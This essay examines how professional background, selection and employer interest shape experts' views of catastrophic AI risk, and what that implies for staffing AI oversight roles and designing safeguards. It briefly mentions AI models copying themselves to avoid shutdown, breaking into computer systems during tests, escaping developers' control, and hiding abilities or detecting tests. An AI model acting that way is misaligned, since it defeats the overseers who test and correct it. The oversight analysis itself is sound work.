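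Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. This is weak evidence against the idea that information alone changes minds. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a course lasting several months might well do more.

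### Company and university researchers

People choose their employers as well as their subjects, so differences between companies and universities are just as hard to interpret. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere. The interviews were about AI that does AI research and a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until the process no longer needs people.

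Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

Twenty out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. The interviewers invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through personal networks, including contacts from a program that trains AI safety researchers. The interviewers also asked how this risk compared with others after participants had been discussing it for most of the interview.

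Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to tell a brilliant idea from a mediocre one. All the researchers from leading companies said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work. One PhD student said that people who raised the subject at universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

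The division had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change with no sudden explosion. The method may also have exaggerated the difference. Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to categorize people's views, and their example prompt included the kind of organization each person worked for. If Claude associated universities with skepticism, that could have affected how it categorized an ambiguous answer.

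Inside knowledge may explain the company researchers' confidence, since they use new models before the public does. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had repeatedly seen arguments against further progress turn out to be false. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so their confidence has held up well so far. But if inside knowledge made a large difference, that difference should also have appeared in LEAP, where industry employees' forecasts of progress did not differ systematically from those of computer scientists. Being right about the pace of progress also doesn't show that an explosion will follow.

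The second explanation is selection. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there, so the gap could exist before anyone starts the job, as in the example of the students.

The third explanation is the employer's interest. Some of the skeptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, who like to hear that a breakthrough is close. Academics have interests too. Their colleagues reward criticism, and one company researcher thought academics were afraid of losing funding.

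Self-interest explains the company researchers' confidence about progress better than it explains their worry. Industry toxicologists considered chemicals less harmful than other toxicologists did, but many of these company researchers called one of their industry's main goals a grave danger. Calling a product dangerous could also be a way to advertise its power, but that motive would make more sense for an executive speaking publicly than for an anonymous interviewee.

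The four former employees might have helped to separate these explanations, because they had inside knowledge but had left their employers. They disagreed about how clear the path was. If inside knowledge were the whole explanation, they should have sounded more like current employees. However, four people are far too few to settle this, and some may have left because they had doubts.

### Groups defined by their views

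The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 are a self-selected group of concerned people, and they may be a small minority of those who could have signed. They would be about 12 percent of 10,000 eligible people, or about 2 percent of 50,000.

The statement shows that working for an AI company doesn't stop people from worrying in public. Still, signing may not have taken much courage, because Dario Amodei and other company leaders signed too. The tools the signers wanted would also slow all the leading companies together, so the signers' employers would not be at a disadvantage.

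Some of the signers' comments suggest that experience changed their minds. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, had worked on testing AI capabilities for three years and still called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at the same company, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. These comments illustrate how inside knowledge could make someone more worried, but people reassured by the same experience would have had no reason to sign.

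A survey from February 2026 covers an even more selective group, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and existential risk research. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median AI researcher's estimate for an extremely bad outcome in the AI Impacts survey. A reader remarked that the guests had been heavily selected for shared beliefs, and one of the organizers accepted this as fair.

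Using such a result as evidence that expertise in AI safety makes people worried would be circular, because few people become leaders of a field devoted to preventing extinction unless they already think extinction is a serious possibility. The disagreement within this selected group is more informative. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent, so working in the same field and attending the same event had not brought them to one view.

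### Can a conversation change a researcher's mind?

If knowledge produces concern, explaining the arguments for AI risk to people who haven't heard them should make them more concerned. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, an application of instrumental convergence.

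The sample was better than most. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have kept out some people who would reply only because they were worried about it. But Gates wrote on LessWrong that the response rate was very low, and that this biased the sample toward friendly people. Friendly people may also be easier to persuade.

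Fifty-five people said at some point that the first argument was valid, and 40 never did. Thirty of the 55 had not heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and intentions. People who had heard of it were only somewhat more likely to accept the argument. A researcher can evidently find the case for concern reasonable without spending years in the AI safety community.

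People could accept the argument without being worried, though. Seventeen said they were more concerned about the misuse of AI than about AI with the wrong goals. Others accepted that the problem was real but expected companies or governments to deal with it.

Gates and Maheen Shermohammed also compared subfields of AI, which is a useful test of training because everyone was an AI researcher but worked on different problems. Fewer than half of those in computer vision and natural language processing accepted the first argument, compared with more than 80 percent in a group that included work on robustness, privacy and fairness as well as long-term safety.

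Nobody working on natural language processing predicted AGI within 50 years, although ChatGPT came out later that year. Perhaps they saw the weaknesses of language models every day and assumed they were permanent. But the groups were small, and chance could explain this result too.

The results also depend on how one defines a subfield. Gates and Shermohammed classified people once by how they described their work in the interview and once by their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Most deep learning researchers did not accept the argument under the first method, but 65 percent did under the second. Because the majority changed with the method, the comparison is too unreliable to show that the subfield caused the view. One person also coded most of the answers, and nobody systematically checked the coding.

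Five to six months after the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, 51 percent of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests that views on AI risk were not fixed before people entered the field, at least in 2022, when many researchers had never considered the question.

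But there was no comparison group, and 2022 was an eventful year for AI, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. Someone who reported a lasting effect could also have become more skeptical, or could have been being polite to an interviewer they liked. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people whom Gates asked (41 percent) said they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so the share for the whole sample is probably lower.

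In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for characteristics that predict whether a conversation will have lasting effects. This would have helped show whether some backgrounds make people more open to the arguments. But Gates called it "a messy process" and gave up on publishing the detailed analysis, so nobody else can check it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk work together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 people in the concerned group were all specialists, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the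 project.

They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
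| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as the skeptics' before the debate and still about 167 times as high afterward. Outside events contributed even to that small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

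Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the gap. The skeptics had spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. This is stronger evidence than Field's correlation, because the researchers measured people's views before and after they learned the arguments in detail. The skeptics' median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

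Different ideas about AI progress don't explain the disagreement either, since the two groups gave nearly the same odds of powerful AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents.

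Part of the gap came from the definition of a catastrophe, which required extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over billions of miserable people would not count. When the researchers asked about a broader set of outcomes over 1,000 years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the two groups were much closer.

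The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested an explanation other than training. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past, which takes several steps, while a skeptic can point to history. The same person might reason either way depending on which side they had to defend.

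The Forecasting Research Institute lists the role of professional training in this difference as a question for future research. The project couldn't answer it because the researchers had chosen participants who disagreed about AI risk. Nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists, so the selection linked background to opinion.

The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether testers would discover that an AI model could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. To show how little a fairly informative event might matter, they described a skeptic whose estimate would rise from 1 percent to 3.4 percent if it happened. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. This is a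 different event, but it is the kind of real demonstration that the skeptics said would influence them more than theory. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether it changed their views.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. They might just follow their friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. In either case, a profession could influence its members without teaching them anything about AI risk, because it changes whose opinions they hear and trust.

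This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent described a change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. So eight weeks without agreement doesn't show that either side was unusually closed-minded.

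Gates's interviews and the debate involved different people, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the 22 forecasters had taken sides before the debate began. Early training may therefore influence people's views more than anything they learn later. If so, its influence would be hard to detect in surveys of established professionals.

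### How to separate training from selection

The best way to test whether training changes people's views would be to find an AI safety course with more qualified applicants than places and have the organizers fill the places by lottery. Everyone in the lottery would have chosen to apply, so any later difference in views between the winners and the losers, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the course and the people the winners met there.

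The researchers should ask everyone the same question, with a fixed definition of catastrophe and a fixed deadline, before the lottery, right after the course and two years later. Suppose that before the lottery, 20 percent of all students and 70 percent of applicants are worried, and that two years later, 79 percent of the winners are worried while the losers are still at 70 percent. The winners are then 59 points above the student body. Of that gap, 50 points come from who chose to apply and 9 from the course.

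The study would need to be much larger than Field's experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent, it would need about 170 people in each group. The researchers would also have to keep track of people who dropped out, because the people the course didn't convince might be the first to stop answering.

A lottery measures only how a course affects people who wanted to take it. Nobody can randomly assign a degree in economics or ten years in cybersecurity, so a lottery can't show how those affect someone's views. For longer training, researchers would need the before-and-after surveys that the nuclear waste studies lacked. Continuing the surveys when people change jobs would help separate the three explanations for the gap between companies and universities.

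| Explanation | What the surveys should find |
|---|---|
| Selection | Future company employees already differ from their classmates before they are hired |
| Inside knowledge | The gap opens once employees use unreleased models and narrows when outsiders get them |
| Employer's interest | The gap opens after hiring, even on subjects where employees know nothing extra, and shrinks after they leave |

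People who leave a company may differ from those who stay, so the last pattern would be the hardest to interpret. The surveys should also be confidential and separate from any job or course application, because applicants who think a safety program wants worried people have a reason to sound worried.

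## Who holds AI oversight roles, and what does the evidence imply for hiring?

Organizations that need to fill an oversight role can't wait years for a study of how training changes people's views. At companies that use AI, the work mostly falls to legal, compliance and privacy teams, while companies that build AI have put technical people in charge of release decisions. The surveys offer little evidence that either choice produces better estimates of catastrophic risk, but some of the work requires particular skills.

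### Companies that use AI

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) presents a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries, run by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. Seventy-seven percent of respondents said their organization was working on AI governance, meaning rules and checks for how it builds or uses AI. About half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams.

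Fifty-seven percent of respondents said their privacy team would become more involved in AI governance, compared with 55 percent for legal and compliance, 53 percent for security and 40 percent for risk management. The survey probably overstates the role of privacy specialists, because the IAPP began as an association for them. It also classifies people by team rather than professional background, so a computer scientist in the compliance department counts as compliance.

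When asked what made AI governance difficult, 49 percent of respondents named a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies. Only 10 of 671 people expected to need no additional staff in the next year. The publishers have an interest in such results, since the IAPP sells a certificate in AI governance and Fuelle's employer, Credo AI, sells software for it. But a lack of technical understanding is plausible in teams made up largely of lawyers and privacy officers.

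Thirty-nine percent of respondents worked at organizations with an AI governance committee. At Mastercard, for example, a team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects. It sends any that might be high-risk to a council of senior leaders, co-led by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. Committees like this can influence what their own company does with AI but can't stop a developer from releasing a model.

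### Companies that build AI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 described the safeguards a model needs before release. It left the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". The company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who trained as a theoretical physicist.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee.

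Kaplan and Kolter both have technical training, but Kaplan had a large financial stake in the company whose models he judged, while Kolter worked mainly at a university. If AI experts resemble toxicologists, that difference could matter more than whether they trained in physics or computer science.

### Government bodies

In March 2024, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the next administration kept the post. Agencies could give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person knew enough about AI. These officers oversee their own agency's use of AI and have no authority over what companies release.

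The US center that tests advanced AI models has had trouble keeping a leader. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him while he was still starting the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, was a former Energy Department official. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, he had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall was resigning after three months.

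Since then, the acting director has been Arvind Raman, who also runs the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) describes Raman as a former dean of engineering at Purdue University whose research covered atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. In about three months, leadership of the center had passed from an AI researcher to a science administrator and then to Raman, an engineer from another field.

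The center's mandate and independence may matter more than who leads it. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president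 could bring it more influence and money.

In October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). He is a lawyer with degrees in engineering and economics, so a survey could count him as a lawyer, an engineer or an economist. The task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The director of national intelligence doesn't license commercial products, so any power to stop a release would have to come from elsewhere.

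The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of CAISI, which gets $10 million a year. Its early leaders included Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government set up the institute in 2023 to test models and advise ministers, and said at the time that it would not be a regulator.

The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power than either of these institutes. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine those that refuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, also refers to the office withdrawing or recalling AI systems it supervises directly. The office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist.

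A panel of 60 scientists advises the office. More than 1,000 people applied to join (University of Hamburg, 2026). Most members are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. They include computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, but also Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, did a doctorate on the evolution of genomes, and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, trained as an economist.

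The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning about a systemic risk, but it can't stop a release. The warning is called a "qualified alert" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### What European law requires

The AI Act is unusual in setting requirements for the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the organization has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments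 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the July amendments left this wording unchanged.

The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

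The amendments delayed both articles, which will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union also weakened a more general rule that required companies to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

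Neither article names a degree or profession, so a bank could appoint a lawyer, an engineer or an experienced loan officer. The act is more specific about staff at the national authorities that approve testing bodies for high-risk AI. They must have the necessary expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights.

The law sets requirements for people who supervise hiring tools, but none of these rules covers the people inside an AI company who decide whether a general-purpose model is safe enough to release.

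### Choosing the most technical candidate

The best argument for hiring the most technical candidate is that release decisions depend on test results. A company might report that its model failed to help with a cyberattack in 500 attempts. An experienced tester would ask whether the model had the right tools, whether anyone had trained it specifically for the task, and whether it could detect that it was being tested. Someone who didn't know to ask these questions would have to trust the company's summary.

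Beyond the level needed to ask such questions, more technical skill doesn't seem to improve estimates of risk. LEAP found no systematic difference between computer scientists' forecasts of AI progress and those of economists or policy experts, and experts of all kinds underestimated progress. Yampolskiy and LeCun are both distinguished computer scientists, but their estimates of existential risk are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong.

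"Technical" is also too vague to rank people by. Raman is an accomplished engineer, but studying materials with an atomic force microscope is poor preparation for testing whether a language model is hiding an ability. A good machine learning researcher may know little about how attackers break into a bank.

Employers would do better to set a minimum standard and test for it directly, for example by giving candidates a safety evaluation with several deliberate faults and seeing how many they find. A candidate who passes would be a better choice than one who fails, even if the first is a lawyer and the second a physicist.

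### Choosing a mix of backgrounds

A mixed panel might do better than the most technical one if its members' mistakes cancel out. Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity, each is right on average, and each one's error has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, they always make the same error.

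When the n errors are added together, the judges' own variances contribute nσ² to the variance of the total. The n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges contribute n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When σ = 1, the (1 − ρ)/n part shrinks as the panel grows, while the ρ part stays the same.

| Correlation between errors | Two judges | Six judges | Limit for a very large panel |
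|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |

Two judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are more accurate than any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.8. Lowering the correlation can therefore improve accuracy much more than adding people.

But different job titles help only if they lower the correlation between experts' errors, and the small differences between professions suggest that they don't lower it much. Suppose that half of the variance in each expert's error comes from mistakes all experts share. The other half makes experts disagree, and profession explains 8 percent of that disagreement, the highest share estimated from Karger and colleagues' growth forecasts.

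The errors of six experts would then correlate at 0.54 if they shared a profession and at 0.50 if they came from different ones. Mixing professions would therefore reduce the error variance from 0.62 to 0.58, or by about 5 percent. If shared mistakes caused only a tenth of the variance, mixing would reduce it by about 19 percent, which is more useful but still far less than the drop from 0.83 to 0.42 in the table.

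Surveys of disagreement can't measure shared error, because people who are wrong in the same direction agree with one another. That error was probably large for AI progress, which experts and superforecasters both underestimated. The formula also assumes that the judges are right on average, and averaging their answers doesn't remove a bias they all share.

The EU's scientific panel shows how hard it is to judge diversity from a list of members. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 are current or former members of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. This overlap is less serious than it sounds, because those five make up only 10 of the panel's 1,770 possible pairs. Even if they agreed about everything, they would raise the average correlation between members' judgments by less than 0.01.

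A shared outlook among people at different institutions would matter far more. Several members have founded or worked for AI safety organizations, and such people may share assumptions even if one studied biology and another computer science.

The Commission chose the panel partly for geographic balance, with at most three members of any nationality. That might lower the correlation more than a mix of occupations would. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' answers differed more by where they had studied than by whether they worked in industry or at a university. But that gap was between people who studied in Asia and those who studied in Europe or North America, and at least 80 percent of the panel must come from the EU and associated European countries.

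### Finding faults

The case for a mix of professional backgrounds is stronger when a panel is looking for faults than when it is averaging judgments, because only one person needs to notice a serious flaw. If each of six reviewers has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If they all have the same training and make the same checks, the chance could stay close to 30 percent.

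People with different training seem to check different things. Meteorologists trained on weather observations noticed problems that concerned climate modelers less, and a security engineer and an ethicist would probably ask different questions about the same AI model. The surveys of forecasts barely test this, because two people could both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and still find different flaws in a safety report.

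This advantage disappears if the panel decides by majority vote, because the one person who saw the flaw could lose five to one. Any member should be able to require a written answer before the release goes ahead. This rule would produce more false alarms. If each of the six has an independent 5 percent chance of raising a groundless objection, about a quarter of harmless releases would face at least one. Most of these objections could be answered in writing with little effort, whereas giving every member a veto would allow them to block harmless releases.

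Direct evidence that committees help is weak. Fuelle and Sentinella say organizations with an AI governance committee reported fewer difficulties. Of the organizations working on AI governance, 49 percent had a committee, compared with 43 percent of those that complained of unclear expectations for AI. The gap is small, and committees are more common in organizations with larger AI governance programs, which may have fewer problems for other reasons. The survey didn't measure whether committees caught more dangerous uses of AI.

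A common objection to mixed panels, that they dilute technical skill, is right when the added members make much larger errors than the experts or mostly repeat the experts' opinions with extra mistakes. A less skilled member who thinks differently can still improve the panel's estimate. Suppose an expert's typical error is 1 and a second person's is larger. If their errors correlate at 0.3, the average of their estimates is more accurate than the expert's alone as long as the second person's typical error is below about 1.46. If their errors correlate at 0.8, that limit falls to about 1.11.

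A panel can avoid much of this problem by giving people different tasks. An ethicist can ask who would be harmed by a mistaken refusal without estimating how well a model writes malicious code. But everyone on the panel needs to understand the test results well enough to know when a technical colleague is bluffing.

### Choosing by tested judgment

An employer could ignore backgrounds and hire people who have shown good judgment. Forecasts are the easiest kind of judgment to test, because they can be scored. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

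It takes many forecasts to tell good judges from lucky ones. Suppose every event in a test has a true probability of 70 percent. Alice always answers 70 percent, and Bob, who is overconfident, always answers 85 percent. After 20 questions, there is about a 24 percent chance that Bob has the better score. The test would need around 290 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference between them.

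Few job candidates have answered 290 forecasting questions about AI. Those who have answered many did so during a period of fast progress, so their forecasts tended to be right or wrong together. A set of 290 such forecasts would therefore contain much less information than 290 independent ones. A candidate's record on other subjects may not predict their accuracy on AI, as the superforecasters' AI forecasts showed.

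Tests of judgment are a better guide when they resemble the job and the people tested have learned how their past judgments turned out, as the helicopter pilots did. Someone who has reviewed 50 AI models has had similar feedback if anyone later checked which problems the reviews missed. An employer can ask candidates for a record of these checks, or give them the exercise with deliberate faults.

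An employer could assess how candidates reason about extinction by asking them to state the best argument against their own view and name a result that would change their estimate. No test can show who is right, because nobody can score those forecasts in time. Answers to such questions are easy to rehearse, so they deserve less weight than a record of real work.

### Should employers ask what candidates believe?

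People who agree about a profession's methods can disagree enormously about AI. An employer that wants its staff to make uncorrelated errors might therefore do better to look for a range of beliefs about AI than a range of academic degrees.

But choosing people by their beliefs about AI has its own risks. Candidates who know whether an employer wants people who are worried about AI or relaxed about it can say what the employer wants to hear. A government could also use beliefs as a reason to remove anyone likely to object to its policy. When the Commerce Department replaced Burns, an official thanked him and said the department had decided to go another way, which left people to guess whether his time at Anthropic had counted against him. Even a suspicion like that could discourage good candidates and make the center's findings harder to trust.

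A fair compromise is for an organization to ask individual candidates how they reason about AI risk, without asking for a numerical estimate, and to seek a range of views when assembling a panel. It can learn people's views from their published work, and it should explain its choices. It should still reject a candidate who says no evidence could change their mind, whether they expect doom or progress, because the purpose of an oversight role is to respond to evidence.

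### Ties to the industry

The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many could return for much more than a government pays. AI evaluators who hope to work for a developer might find reasons to doubt unfavorable results, as industry toxicologists did with animal tests.

Members of the EU's panel of AI experts may not be employees or contractors of an AI provider during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Former employees are eligible, and the panel includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Banning everyone who had ever worked at a leading AI company would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude people who know how the companies test models and where they cut corners.

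Former employees of AI companies aren't necessarily friendly to their old employer. Some leave because they think it is reckless, and they may judge it too harshly. Rules about specific conflicts of interest are therefore more useful than assumptions about which side someone is on. An evaluator could sell any shares in AI companies, stay out of decisions about a recent employer, and agree to wait a year or two after leaving the role before joining a company they have evaluated.

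The same rules should apply to nonprofit funders. A researcher who depends on a grantmaker that considers AI an existential threat has a reason not to conclude that the threat is small, just as an industry scientist has a reason not to conclude that a product is dangerous.

### Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

Even perfect estimates wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a release has benefits worth B, a disaster would cause losses of L, and the release has probability p of causing that disaster. Someone who compares only expected gains and losses would approve the release if p is less than B/L.

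Two officials might agree that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster but disagree about how bad the disaster would be, and training in machine learning doesn't show which of them is right. If one thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad as the benefits are good, the expected harm is a tenth of the benefit and the release should go ahead. If the other gives great weight to future generations and thinks it would be 100,000 times as bad, the expected harm is ten times the benefit and the release should not go ahead.

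Some people also reject the calculation, for example because those who would bear the risk never agreed to it. Life scientists in the nuclear waste survey objected to such risks more strongly than physicists and engineers did. A panel of only engineers could therefore accept different risks than a mixed panel, even if both made the same estimates. The averaging formula doesn't account for this reason to mix backgrounds.

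One solution is to have experts estimate the risk and have someone who answers to the public decide how much is acceptable. The AI Act already contains a version of this separation. National authorities that approve testing bodies must have different people assess each body and decide whether to approve it. The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, which makes the decisions. At AI companies, the same executives may both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

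Critics can fairly reply that the two jobs are never fully separate. Experts who decide to test for bioweapons and not for discrimination have already judged which harms matter. They may also give a cautious estimate because they expect politicians to take too many risks. Publishing the definition of each harm and the limit of acceptable risk before testing begins would make such choices easier to see and stop a company from changing the limit after an awkward result.

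### Safeguards that don't depend on whom you hire

Several safeguards would help regardless of the overseers' backgrounds. The simplest is to disclose interests, as the European Commission does by publishing the panel members' biographies and declarations. Disclosure lets outsiders notice a conflict but doesn't remove it, and people may feel freer to give biased advice once they have disclosed an interest. It works best together with a rule about who must stay out of a decision.

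Overseers should also write down their estimates privately before they discuss a model. If the most senior person speaks first and everyone else adjusts, a panel of six may provide little more information than one person. Collecting the estimates first keeps one member's errors from spreading to the others. This takes little effort, and for a panel that usually defers to its chair, it might improve the estimates more than replacing half the members with people from other professions.

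An organization can ask its overseers for probability estimates and score them later. Before a release, each overseer might give the chance that outside researchers will get past the model's safeguards within 30 days, or that the model will take a serious unauthorized action within 90. Unlike a catastrophe, these events happen often enough to provide feedback. After several years, the organization would know whether its security specialists were too pessimistic or its managers too relaxed.

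Overseers' predictions are hard to score fully because when they block a model, nobody finds out what would have happened after its release, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. A panel that blocked every model it feared could be scored only on the ones it thought safe. It would help to ask overseers to predict the results of tests that will take place whether or not the model is released, such as whether an independent team will find a particular dangerous ability.

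Independent review is the hardest of these safeguards to ignore, if the reviewers can publish. Outsiders can catch mistakes in a public evaluation even if everyone on the original team had the same training. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing removed that check on its work, and appointing a better-qualified director wouldn't restore it. Some details must stay secret, because a full account of how a model helped with a bioweapon could help someone make one. A center could still publish its methods and overall findings and let a few cleared outsiders examine the rest, much as banks have independent validators examine models that the public never sees.

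Overseers also need enough job security to deliver bad news. Members of the EU's panel serve 24-month terms, while CAISSI has lost two directors since April. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or failure to do the job, would let an overseer of any background report that a model is unsafe without expecting to be replaced for it.
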